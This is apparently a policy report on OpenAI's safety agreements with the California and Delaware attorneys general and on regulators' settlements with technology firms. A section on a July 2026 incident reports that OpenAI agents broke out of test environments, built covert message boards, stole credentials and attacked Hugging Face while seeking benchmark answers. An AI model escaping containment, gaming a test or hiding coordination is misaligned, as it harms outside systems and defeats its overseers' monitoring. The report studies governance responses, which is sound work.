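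The evaluator can make the combined term harder to game by changing the staged break-ins each quarter and checking a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. The evaluator also needs to check the written rules for each run, since a company could permit almost everything in advance. Still, those rules would at least exist before the incident, while a company can explain its intentions afterwards.

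In the incident of 20 September, the agent reached a public chatbot service, InfoCom reports. This would arguably not breach the outcome term, because the operator lets the public use the service. Under the governance term, the committee could have stopped the run if somebody had told it in time. The combined term would cover the escape itself, provided the rules for the run prohibited internet access. OpenAI would have had five days to report the escape, and an outside evaluator would have had to confirm the repair before the affected run could restart.

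## OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI made safety promises to two state attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, who agreed in return not to oppose a change in its corporate structure. OpenAI therefore has less freedom to change these promises than Anthropic had with its threshold pledge, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 without needing anyone's consent.

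### The bargain

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco. It later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that any profit above 100 times an investor's original investment would have gone to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The company would have run the whole business, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

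OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise more money. *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion funding round, could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of 2025. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that many potential investors had stayed away because of the nonprofit's control, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that the restructuring was necessary, because he thought a limit on returns of 100 times the original investment would hardly deter investors. Even if he was right, a lawsuit by either attorney general could have made OpenAI miss SoftBank's deadline.

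Both attorneys general had power over OpenAI because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the recapitalization.

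In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the idea of ending the nonprofit's control. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) linked the decision to its talks with both attorneys general and to advice from civic leaders. Negotiations continued until late October.

OpenAI obtained a conventional share structure without profit limits, which made it easier to sell shares to the public. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The foundation also kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Obsolete describes the result as a modest success for governance and an enormous financial loss for the nonprofit, which might have earned far more under the old profit limits.

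### The memorandum's paragraphs by kind

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains 20 paragraphs of governance and process terms, but no safety outcome.

| Kind | Paragraphs | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 2, 3, 5–11, 14–16 | The nonprofit's control, the mission, directors' duties and independence, the Safety and Security Committee |
| Process | 4, 12, 13, 17–21 | Publishing OpenAI's charter, measures for teenagers, resources for the nonprofit, public reports, meetings, notices, expert advice, training for directors |
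| Location | 1 | Both headquarters stay in California |
| The attorney general's promise | 22 | No objection to the restructuring, on conditions |
| Legal provisions | 23–28 | Other litigation, the court for disputes, termination, reserved rights |

The promise about headquarters is the closest to an outcome term because it specifies a result that anyone can check. Even this promise is subject to the directors' other legal duties.

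### Who decides about safety, and on what grounds

Under paragraph 8, directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's directors and the members of its Safety and Security Committee may not do so on safety questions.

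If another week of safety tests would cost the company $200 million in sales, a director may not count the lost sales as a reason to skip the tests. But the director could argue that an earlier release serves the mission, because people would benefit sooner or because the revenue would pay for safety research. Outsiders can read the rule in the company's charter, but they can hardly confirm a director's real reasons.

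The rule also covers the nonprofit's financial interests as a large shareholder. Not For Private Gain worries that the promise of extra shares rewards fast growth and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The coalition also regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee within the nonprofit and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in a contract between the nonprofit and the company and in a board resolution of September 2024. Neither document is public, but OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, so Bonta's office can check the committee's powers.

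Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures or halt a release before a model reaches any of OpenAI's risk thresholds, or for reasons that no threshold covers. For example, it could halt the release of a model that had passed every test if it thought the tests were poor. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

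The strongest measure listed in paragraph 11 is halting a release, but a model can do damage before it is released. The committee also oversees safety in model development, so it could presumably demand safer conditions for training and internal tests. The unpublished documents may determine whether it could stop a training run altogether.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend all board and committee meetings of the for-profit company. Under paragraph 10, he receives whatever safety information its board receives. This is useful if managers keep the board informed, but it does not entitle him to see an engineer's warning that never reaches the board.

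### The attorney general's continuing role

Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee meet Bonta's office twice a year, in addition to the quarterly meetings with senior people from the company. OpenAI must work with the office beforehand to set an agenda.

Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any of four changes: a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under paragraph 20, the notice counts only if it includes all material facts, and the attorney general's office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The attorney general cannot veto the change but has three weeks to prepare a challenge. All four triggers concern ownership, purpose or location, so even a serious safety incident requires no notice under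 paragraph 19.

OpenAI cannot simply abandon the memorandum if competitors are less careful, because paragraph 24 lets a court settle disputes and paragraph 27 requires both sides' consent to end it. But the nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board may decide to give them up. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach.

### The promise about teenagers

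The promise in paragraph 12 of continued "measures" for teenagers and others is surprisingly weak, given that the risk to young users was one of the attorneys general's main concerns during the negotiations. In a September 2025 letter to OpenAI's board about reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides, Bonta and Jennings wrote, "The recent deaths are unacceptable" (quoted in Obsolete).

According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, Bonta supported a California bill that proposed to keep companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable of" encouraging self-harm, among other things. Companies could have faced penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's test concerned what the product might do, which is close to an outcome term. The memorandum is much less strict and contains nothing comparable. The attorneys general may have accepted less precision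 here in exchange for stronger terms elsewhere, or may have preferred to leave the subject to legislation, but the public record does not show the reason.

### How Delaware's terms differ

Delaware's agreement is a Statement of No Objection, which Jennings issued on 28 October 2025. Its substance is largely the same as California's. In a paragraph-by-paragraph comparison, Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the California memorandum and finds a Delaware counterpart for 18 of them. The other two are specific to California and concern the location of the headquarters and the nonprofit's charitable assets there. Delaware also did not ask for notice before OpenAI moves a headquarters out of California.

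The two officials described their aims differently. Jennings emphasised safety over profit, the nonprofit's control, and its fair treatment in the transaction. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) also lists safety and the proper use of charitable assets, but adds OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state.

A second state's agreement is still useful because Jennings can act on a breach even if Bonta or a successor prefers not to. She has said her office is "not shy" about going to court.

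### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published its assessment of OpenAI's compliance. The coalition had opposed the restructuring and wants stricter oversight, so OpenAI would probably judge several points differently.

| Verdict of Not For Private Gain | Paragraphs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1–4, 11 | Public evidence, such as court testimony about the committee |
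| Presumed compliant | 5–7, 9, 10, 18, 19, 21 | No sign of a breach, but little public evidence |
| Partially compliant | 12 | Some new protections for minors, and lawsuits that call them inadequate |
| Potentially noncompliant | 8, 13, 15 | Safety incidents, few resources for the nonprofit, directors' business ties |
| Uncertain | 16 | No confirmation that three required board committees exist |
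| To be determined | 14, 17 | Deadlines still ahead |

The coalition found no definite breach, but it could only presume compliance with eight of the 20 terms. A regulator can easily verify compliance with some governance terms that the public cannot check. For example, Bonta's office knows whether the quarterly meetings have taken place, but nothing about their frequency or content is public.

Paragraph 14 is the clearest success. It gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed two new directors in July 2026, but both also joined the company's board. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, it added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone.

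The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that graded OpenAI after a year, concludes that the company met the minimum requirement but not the intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The site also suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move after the attack on Hugging Face. That may be partly true, but Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a new director who understands the nonprofit's responsibility for safety, and Christiano's background fits that request. The deadline also meant that OpenAI had to appoint someone, whatever its motives.

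The best evidence about the committee is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He added that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no resistance.

When the attorneys general announced their agreements, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony weakens this objection, since a committee that delays models has some influence. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may predate the memorandum, because the committee has had its powers since 2024.

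The committee's resources are a weaker point. Under paragraph 13, the company must provide the nonprofit with the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help it oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In the Musk trial, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so his answer doesn't prove that the committee lacks support.

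The memorandum also does not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, most recently its Preparedness team, shortly before the attack. OpenAI may have moved some of their work elsewhere. But a committee relies on employees to find problems, and OpenAI can reorganise those employees without breaching the memorandum.

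Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and the board itself decides who is independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the others have business ties that could affect their judgement. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and says that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. OpenAI has met the wording of paragraph 15 if the board has considered such ties and found them harmless.

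The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain made its assessment in September 2026. The first anniversary passed in late October, apparently without news coverage of a report, though OpenAI could have published one quietly. If it has not, it may have missed a deadline, depending on whether "annually" means within 12 months or once per reporting year. A report might not reveal much about the committee anyway, because the memorandum requires it to cover only progress towards the mission.

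### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The following chronology comes mainly from Not For Private Gain, which draws on disclosures by OpenAI and its researchers and on an outside investigation.

- **May:** Agents in separate test environments began to exchange messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand its significance.
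- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the message board.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found another way to communicate.
- **Mid-July:** About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions.
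- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that they were.

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the agents were looking for the answers to a benchmark, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or data.

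OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' chain of thought were not running on these evaluations. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards, isolated its test environments better and invested more in stopping misaligned behaviour. The Safety and Security Committee was to oversee OpenAI's own investigation.

How the committee's conduct should be judged depends on what it knew before the attack, which is not public. If nobody had told it about the message board or the crashed server, it had no opportunity to use its powers. If somebody had, its members had to decide whether the evaluations could safely continue.

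The memorandum's strongest safety terms do not apply well to the incident. OpenAI was testing these models internally, so there was no release to halt. The rule on considering only the mission applies to directors and committee members, but the known decisions to continue and resume the evaluations are attributed only to staff or to the company generally. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI potentially noncompliant with this rule because of the attack and other incidents. Establishing a breach would require evidence that a director or committee member had made a safety decision for a commercial reason.

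The information terms had gaps as well. Paragraph 19 did not require OpenAI to give notice of the early warnings. OpenAI might have mentioned them at a quarterly meeting, but a June meeting could have taken place before anyone at the company understood what was happening. Bonta's office has said it was "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report. The statement does not show whether the memorandum helped.

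### California's lawsuit

Several states asked OpenAI for explanations, including 15 that jointly demanded transparency on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena. On 16 November 2026, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company in the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators the same day.

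The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Under the first law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also alleges that agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cites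 access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

The nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's tests create for anyone with an internet-connected computer. California argues that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. It says the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It separately alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

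According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent reaching an outside website might count as a loss of control even if it did no damage.

Using this figure in a lawsuit could discourage other companies from counting their own incidents, much as a cap on incidents would. But the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages, so a company that refuses to count or disclose its incidents could be accused of obstruction instead.

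California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The defendants include the charity whose assets Bonta supervises, so part of any penalty could come from money meant for charitable purposes.

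OpenAI rejects the state's description of its conduct. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and that it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

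Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have had similar incidents. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. The other developers' incidents might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they would not show that its public statements about those precautions were accurate.

The state does not have to prove a breach of the memorandum for either of its two claims. Bonta could still cite the memorandum as evidence, for example to show what OpenAI had told his office about its safety oversight. Signing the memorandum did not prevent him from suing, because paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

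A claim for breach would have been difficult because OpenAI promised California a committee with certain powers, but did not promise that its test environments would be secure or that its agents would stay inside them. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the lawsuit would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. These would also be mainly process terms, but ordered by a court.

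## What regulators write into negotiated orders and undertakings

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could end in a judgment or a settlement. Regulators have long settled cases with technology companies, and those settlements show what regulators ask for when they can fine a company or take it to court. Like the Accord, they rely heavily on governance and process terms, but they define these terms much more exactly and sometimes add a flat prohibition.

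### From investigation to penalty

A settlement usually starts with an investigation. The company then offers terms, the two sides negotiate, and outsiders sometimes comment. Once the regulator or a court makes the terms binding, the regulator monitors compliance and can seek a penalty for a breach. A recent Italian case followed these steps through the monitoring stage.

The Italian competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. It suspected that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a chatbot's answers. The investigation began on 2 April 2025 (AGCM, 2025). The authority got no response when it tried to send DeepSeek the notice, so it published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June (DeepSeek, *Formulario impegni*, 2025).

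A regulator can demand evidence during an investigation. The AGCM sent DeepSeek a request for information, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has statutory powers to compel it. A government that only wants a pledge has to rely on what companies volunteer and what journalists or victims find out.

DeepSeek asked to see the AGCM's file in August and submitted draft commitments in mid-September. It had good reason to offer them, because the AGCM could otherwise have ruled that it had broken the law. A government seeking a voluntary pledge usually has no such case against the company. If the company refuses, officials can criticise it or ask the legislature for a law.

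The AGCM held a hearing with DeepSeek on 16 September. The company revised its offer on 22 September and again on 21 November. The authority could have rejected any version and continued the case.

The AGCM also asked Italy's communications authority, AGCom, for an opinion. AGCom declined because it considers DeepSeek subject to the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces in Italy. It also reserved the right to act separately, so a company that settles with one regulator may still have to deal with another. In the United States, the FTC normally invites public comment on a settlement before making it final, unless the settlement goes to a judge for approval.

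On 16 December 2025 the AGCM made DeepSeek's commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. In this kind of exchange, the company avoids an official finding that it broke the law, and the regulator gets enforceable terms without having to win a case.

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments and 120 days to report to the AGCM. The AGCM can reopen the case if DeepSeek does not comply, if the facts change, or if DeepSeek supplied incomplete or misleading information. The Accord contains no remedies, but a breach of DeepSeek's commitments carries a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and after repeated breaches the AGCM can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. A fine could be hard to collect because DeepSeek has no offices outside China.

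### The Facebook order of 2019

In 2012 Facebook, now called Meta, settled a privacy case with the FTC. It promised not to misrepresent how it protected users' data and to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken both promises, for example by sharing people's data with apps that their friends used, even when those people had chosen more restrictive settings. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

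The 2012 settlement made this penalty possible, because the FTC obtained the $5 billion under a provision for companies that violate an existing FTC order. The settlement therefore increased what the FTC could later demand, even though Facebook allegedly did not keep it. The California memorandum, by comparison, sets no penalty.

The FTC's commissioners approved the new settlement by three votes to two. It also needed court approval, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) gave nine months later.

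Meta has since also signed the Accord, so it has made promises on similar subjects to both a regulator and a president. The table's right-hand column comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

| Subject | The Accord | The Facebook order |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | An independent committee receives reports and ensures repairs | Independent directors with relevant experience meet at least four times a year |
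| Outside assessor | The company chooses an independent external auditor or evaluator | The company chooses, but the FTC can refuse approval; assessments cover the first 180 days and then every two years |
| Evidence for the assessment | Not specified | Findings may not rely mainly on what management says |
| Personal responsibility | None | The chief executive and compliance officers certify compliance every quarter and every year |
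| Incidents | No duty to tell the government | A report to the FTC within 30 days if an outside party misuses the data of 500 or more users, with updates every 30 days |
| Government access | None in the four layers | On written request, documents and sworn testimony; interviews with employees who agree |
| Duration | No fixed term | 20 years |

The FTC took steps to protect Facebook's privacy committee from Mark Zuckerberg's voting control. The board can appoint or remove its members only on the recommendation of another committee of independent directors. Facebook also had to change its certificate of incorporation, and the FTC says that removing a member now takes a supermajority. Facebook can remove the compliance officers who run its privacy programme from that role only if a majority of the privacy committee agrees.

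The assessor also has a stronger position than Apollo Research. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo, whereas Facebook must give the assessor all relevant material except what is legally privileged. The assessor may not withhold documents from the FTC as confidential or as trade secrets, and meets the committee every quarter without managers present.

Exact wording can still leave gaps. The FTC's announcement describes a deadline of 30 days from discovering an incident, but under the order the 30 days begin only when Facebook has "verified or otherwise confirmed" the incident. A slow internal inquiry therefore delays the report.

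The quarterly certificates have a similar gap. The chief executive declares that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements and that the company has corrected or disclosed every material breach it is aware of. He may rely on his own knowledge, certificates from staff and summaries of reports. A false certificate exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, but a badly informed chief executive could sign one believing it to be true.

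The FTC's order requires Facebook to report privacy incidents promptly but does not limit their number, even though the FTC had enough leverage to obtain $5 billion. A limit would have rewarded Facebook for not looking for incidents.

The order does contain several precise prohibitions and required results. Facebook may not target advertising using phone numbers that users supplied for account security. When a user deletes information, Facebook must end outside apps' access to it on Facebook's servers within 30 days, with a few exceptions. An engineer could test whether an app can still access a deleted photo. Facebook also largely controls whether it complies, so it could estimate the cost of compliance in advance.

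### LabMD and the word "reasonable"

The FTC had reason to be exact in 2019, because it had lost a case over vague wording the year before. It had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security programme, and LabMD challenged the order in a federal appeals court. The court ruled for the company in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018).

The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but still found the order unenforceable (Justia, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2018). The order required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (opinion quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2018).

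The order would have been hard to enforce because the FTC would have needed clear and convincing evidence that LabMD had violated it. Suppose LabMD let its staff use short passwords. The FTC's expert testifies that reasonable security requires long ones. LabMD's expert replies that short passwords are fine if the system locks after three wrong attempts. The judge cannot tell from the word "reasonable" which expert is right, so the evidence of a violation is hardly clear and convincing. Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific in Its Data Security* adds that, in the court's view, such an order would effectively leave a judge to manage the overhaul of LabMD's security.

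Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that the ruling cast doubt on whether similar requirements in most of the FTC's existing data security settlements could be enforced. The same doubt applied to Facebook's promise of a reasonable privacy programme in the 2012 order. Facebook settled in 2019, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have enforced that promise.

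In January 2020 Andrew Smith, the FTC's director of consumer protection, announced three changes to its data security orders. *FTC Touts Revisions To Its Data Security Orders* reports that the orders had become more specific, made outside assessors more accountable, and involved boards and senior executives. The steps they prescribe include yearly employee training, access controls, monitoring, software updates and encryption, according to JD Supra's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders Following Criticism*. Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection* lists the seven orders from 2019 that already used the new form, including one against the credit bureau Equifax.

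The FTC hoped the changes would "improve order enforceability", as quoted in *New and improved*. In the title of their paper, *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*, Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020) reject the claim that the orders were better.

A judge can check attendance records to see whether every employee had training last year. A regulator that wants an order it can enforce therefore has its own reason to require checkable steps, whatever the company would accept. This helps explain why even a powerful counterparty such as a regulator often ends up with governance and process terms.

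However, a company can complete every step and still have poor security. To prevent this, the Facebook order keeps a general duty to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and lists what the programme must include at a minimum. If the company disputed its duties in court, the FTC would probably find the listed steps much easier to enforce than the general duty.

But LabMD does not rule out outcome terms. The court objected partly because the order contained no prohibitions, and an order never to store patients' records unencrypted would probably have been specific enough. A ban on AI models entering outside systems without permission could also be specific enough if the parties defined "permission". The Accord's "robust" controls probably could not, because two experts could disagree about "robust" just as they could about "reasonable".

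### X: deleting training data

In three cases about AI, regulators obtained promises that were at least partly about results. The Irish case produced the clearest one.

In 2024 the social media platform X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, an AI system it offered to paying users. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for X in the European Union, believed this violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. X refused the regulator's requests to stop using the posts or to delay the next version of Grok, according to The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024).

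The Data Protection Commission went to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask a judge, in urgent cases, to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's processing of personal data. No lead regulator in the EU had taken such action before (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). X called the proposed orders "draconian" and said it had always complied with the GDPR, but on 8 August 2024 it agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August.

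Less than four weeks later, X gave the court a permanent undertaking to delete that data and not process it. The regulator then agreed to end the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The undertaking specifies both the data and the result, so it is about as precise as an outcome term can be.

X's lawyer told the court that the company had already deleted the data, but an outsider could not confirm this without access to X's systems, and neither the regulator's announcements nor The Journal mentions an independent inspection. The undertaking covers the data but not what a model has already learned from it. The judge remarked in August that X seemed to be using the posts for training, yet The Journal's account mentions no duty to retrain or withdraw a model. X's main incentive to comply is that it made the promise to a court, which can punish a breach more readily than a regulator can start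 a new case.

### Pieces: the accuracy of a claim about accuracy

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, and at least four Texas hospitals used its products, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and that the advertising violated the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

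The Texas Attorney General and Pieces settled in September 2024 through an assurance of voluntary compliance. *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (Privacy World, 2024) cites section 17.58 of the Act as the legal basis. Pieces denied any violation (Troutman, 2024).

If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, its settlement with the Texas attorney general requires it to explain what the figure means and how it calculated it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety* adds that the company must disclose known risks of error and must not misrepresent its products.

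The settlement does not set a maximum error rate. Pieces could comply by advertising a higher one with a proper explanation, or by advertising none. Texas regulated the truth of the company's accuracy claims, which is what a law on deceptive trade practices covers.

The state can check the disclosures by reading the company's marketing. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to confirm the rate itself, and someone with medical knowledge would have to compare each one with the patient's record.

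The auditor would also need a definition of "severe". Pieces complained that the attorney general had misrepresented the settlement, which the company said did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry had no common way to classify hallucinations in summaries of hospital patients' records, as Alder reports in The HIPAA Journal. If Texas had wanted to limit the error rate, it would first have had to decide how to measure it.

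### DeepSeek: warnings and a promise to improve

The AGCM brought its case against DeepSeek under articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which concern unfair commercial practices. Article 27(7) lets the AGCM accept commitments and make them binding. DeepSeek had previously displayed a short English notice that its answers were "for reference only", even to people who wrote in Italian.

Under its new commitments, DeepSeek must display a permanent notice in Italian below the box where users type, stating that AI generated the content, that it may contain inaccuracies and that users should always check it. The notice also appears on the registration page, and a shorter version follows answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms of use, which were previously available only in English, according to GALA's *Transparency of information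 and generative artificial intelligence*. Anyone in Italy can check whether DeepSeek has kept these commitments by opening the website and typing a question.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce the number of hallucinations, but set no target, baseline or test. The methods it described were filtering its training data, training models on specially written questions and answers, penalising hallucinations during training, and giving models access to current and authoritative sources. Its filing says it had already taken several of these measures, which makes it even harder to say what would count as a breach. DeepSeek also agreed to train its staff in Italian consumer law.

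DeepSeek had to file reports within 90 days proving that it had carried out the commitments. In these reports, the company could show that staff attended a workshop or that it filtered some data, but without an agreed test it could not convincingly show that the chatbot makes fewer false statements.

The AGCM considered the warnings sufficient to resolve its concerns and welcomed the technical measures as an addition. It accepted that current technology cannot eliminate hallucinations. The regulator obtained precise terms on what users can see, but only a loose promise on the result they probably care about most. In January, Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) correctly reported the settlement as binding, but only some of the commitments are precise enough for this to matter much.

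### Newer cases

The DeepSeek decision does not bind other developers, but the AGCM soon obtained similar commitments from two other companies. On 30 April 2026 it announced settlements with the French developer Mistral and with NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) describes permanent warnings in Italian and clearer information before people register or buy. NOVA AI must also explain that it does not combine or process the chatbots' answers. The announcement mentions a promise to invest in reducing hallucinations only for DeepSeek. The AGCM fined none of the three companies, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

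A privacy case against Meta also ended in 2026, when a San Francisco court ordered the company on 3 March to pay $50 million and follow detailed rules on the data it shares with app developers, as PPC Land's *California court signs $50M Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls* (2026) reports. Meta's settlement with the FTC had not protected it from this case, which Attorney General Bonta had brought over similar allegations.

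### Pledges and regulators' agreements compared

Agreements with regulators are generally more precise and easier to enforce than pledges to governments, but narrower, because each covers only what the underlying law covers, such as misleading claims or the use of personal data. None of the agreements described here sets a maximum rate of harm. The left-hand column of the table refers mainly to the Accord.

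| | Pledge to a government | Agreement with a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Leverage** | Publicity, goodwill and the prospect of a law | A case that the regulator can pursue if talks fail |
| **Evidence** | Mostly what the company volunteers | Documents and answers that the regulator can demand, often after the settlement too |
| **Precision** | Low: "robust" controls, with standards to follow | High for warnings, meetings and reports; low for DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations |
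| **Remedy** | Criticism | A reopened case, a fine or action in court |
| **Duration** | As long as the company chooses | 20 years for Facebook, permanent for X, unlimited for DeepSeek |
| **Kind of term** | Governance and process | Governance and process, with prohibitions or results where the parties can define them exactly |

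## How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

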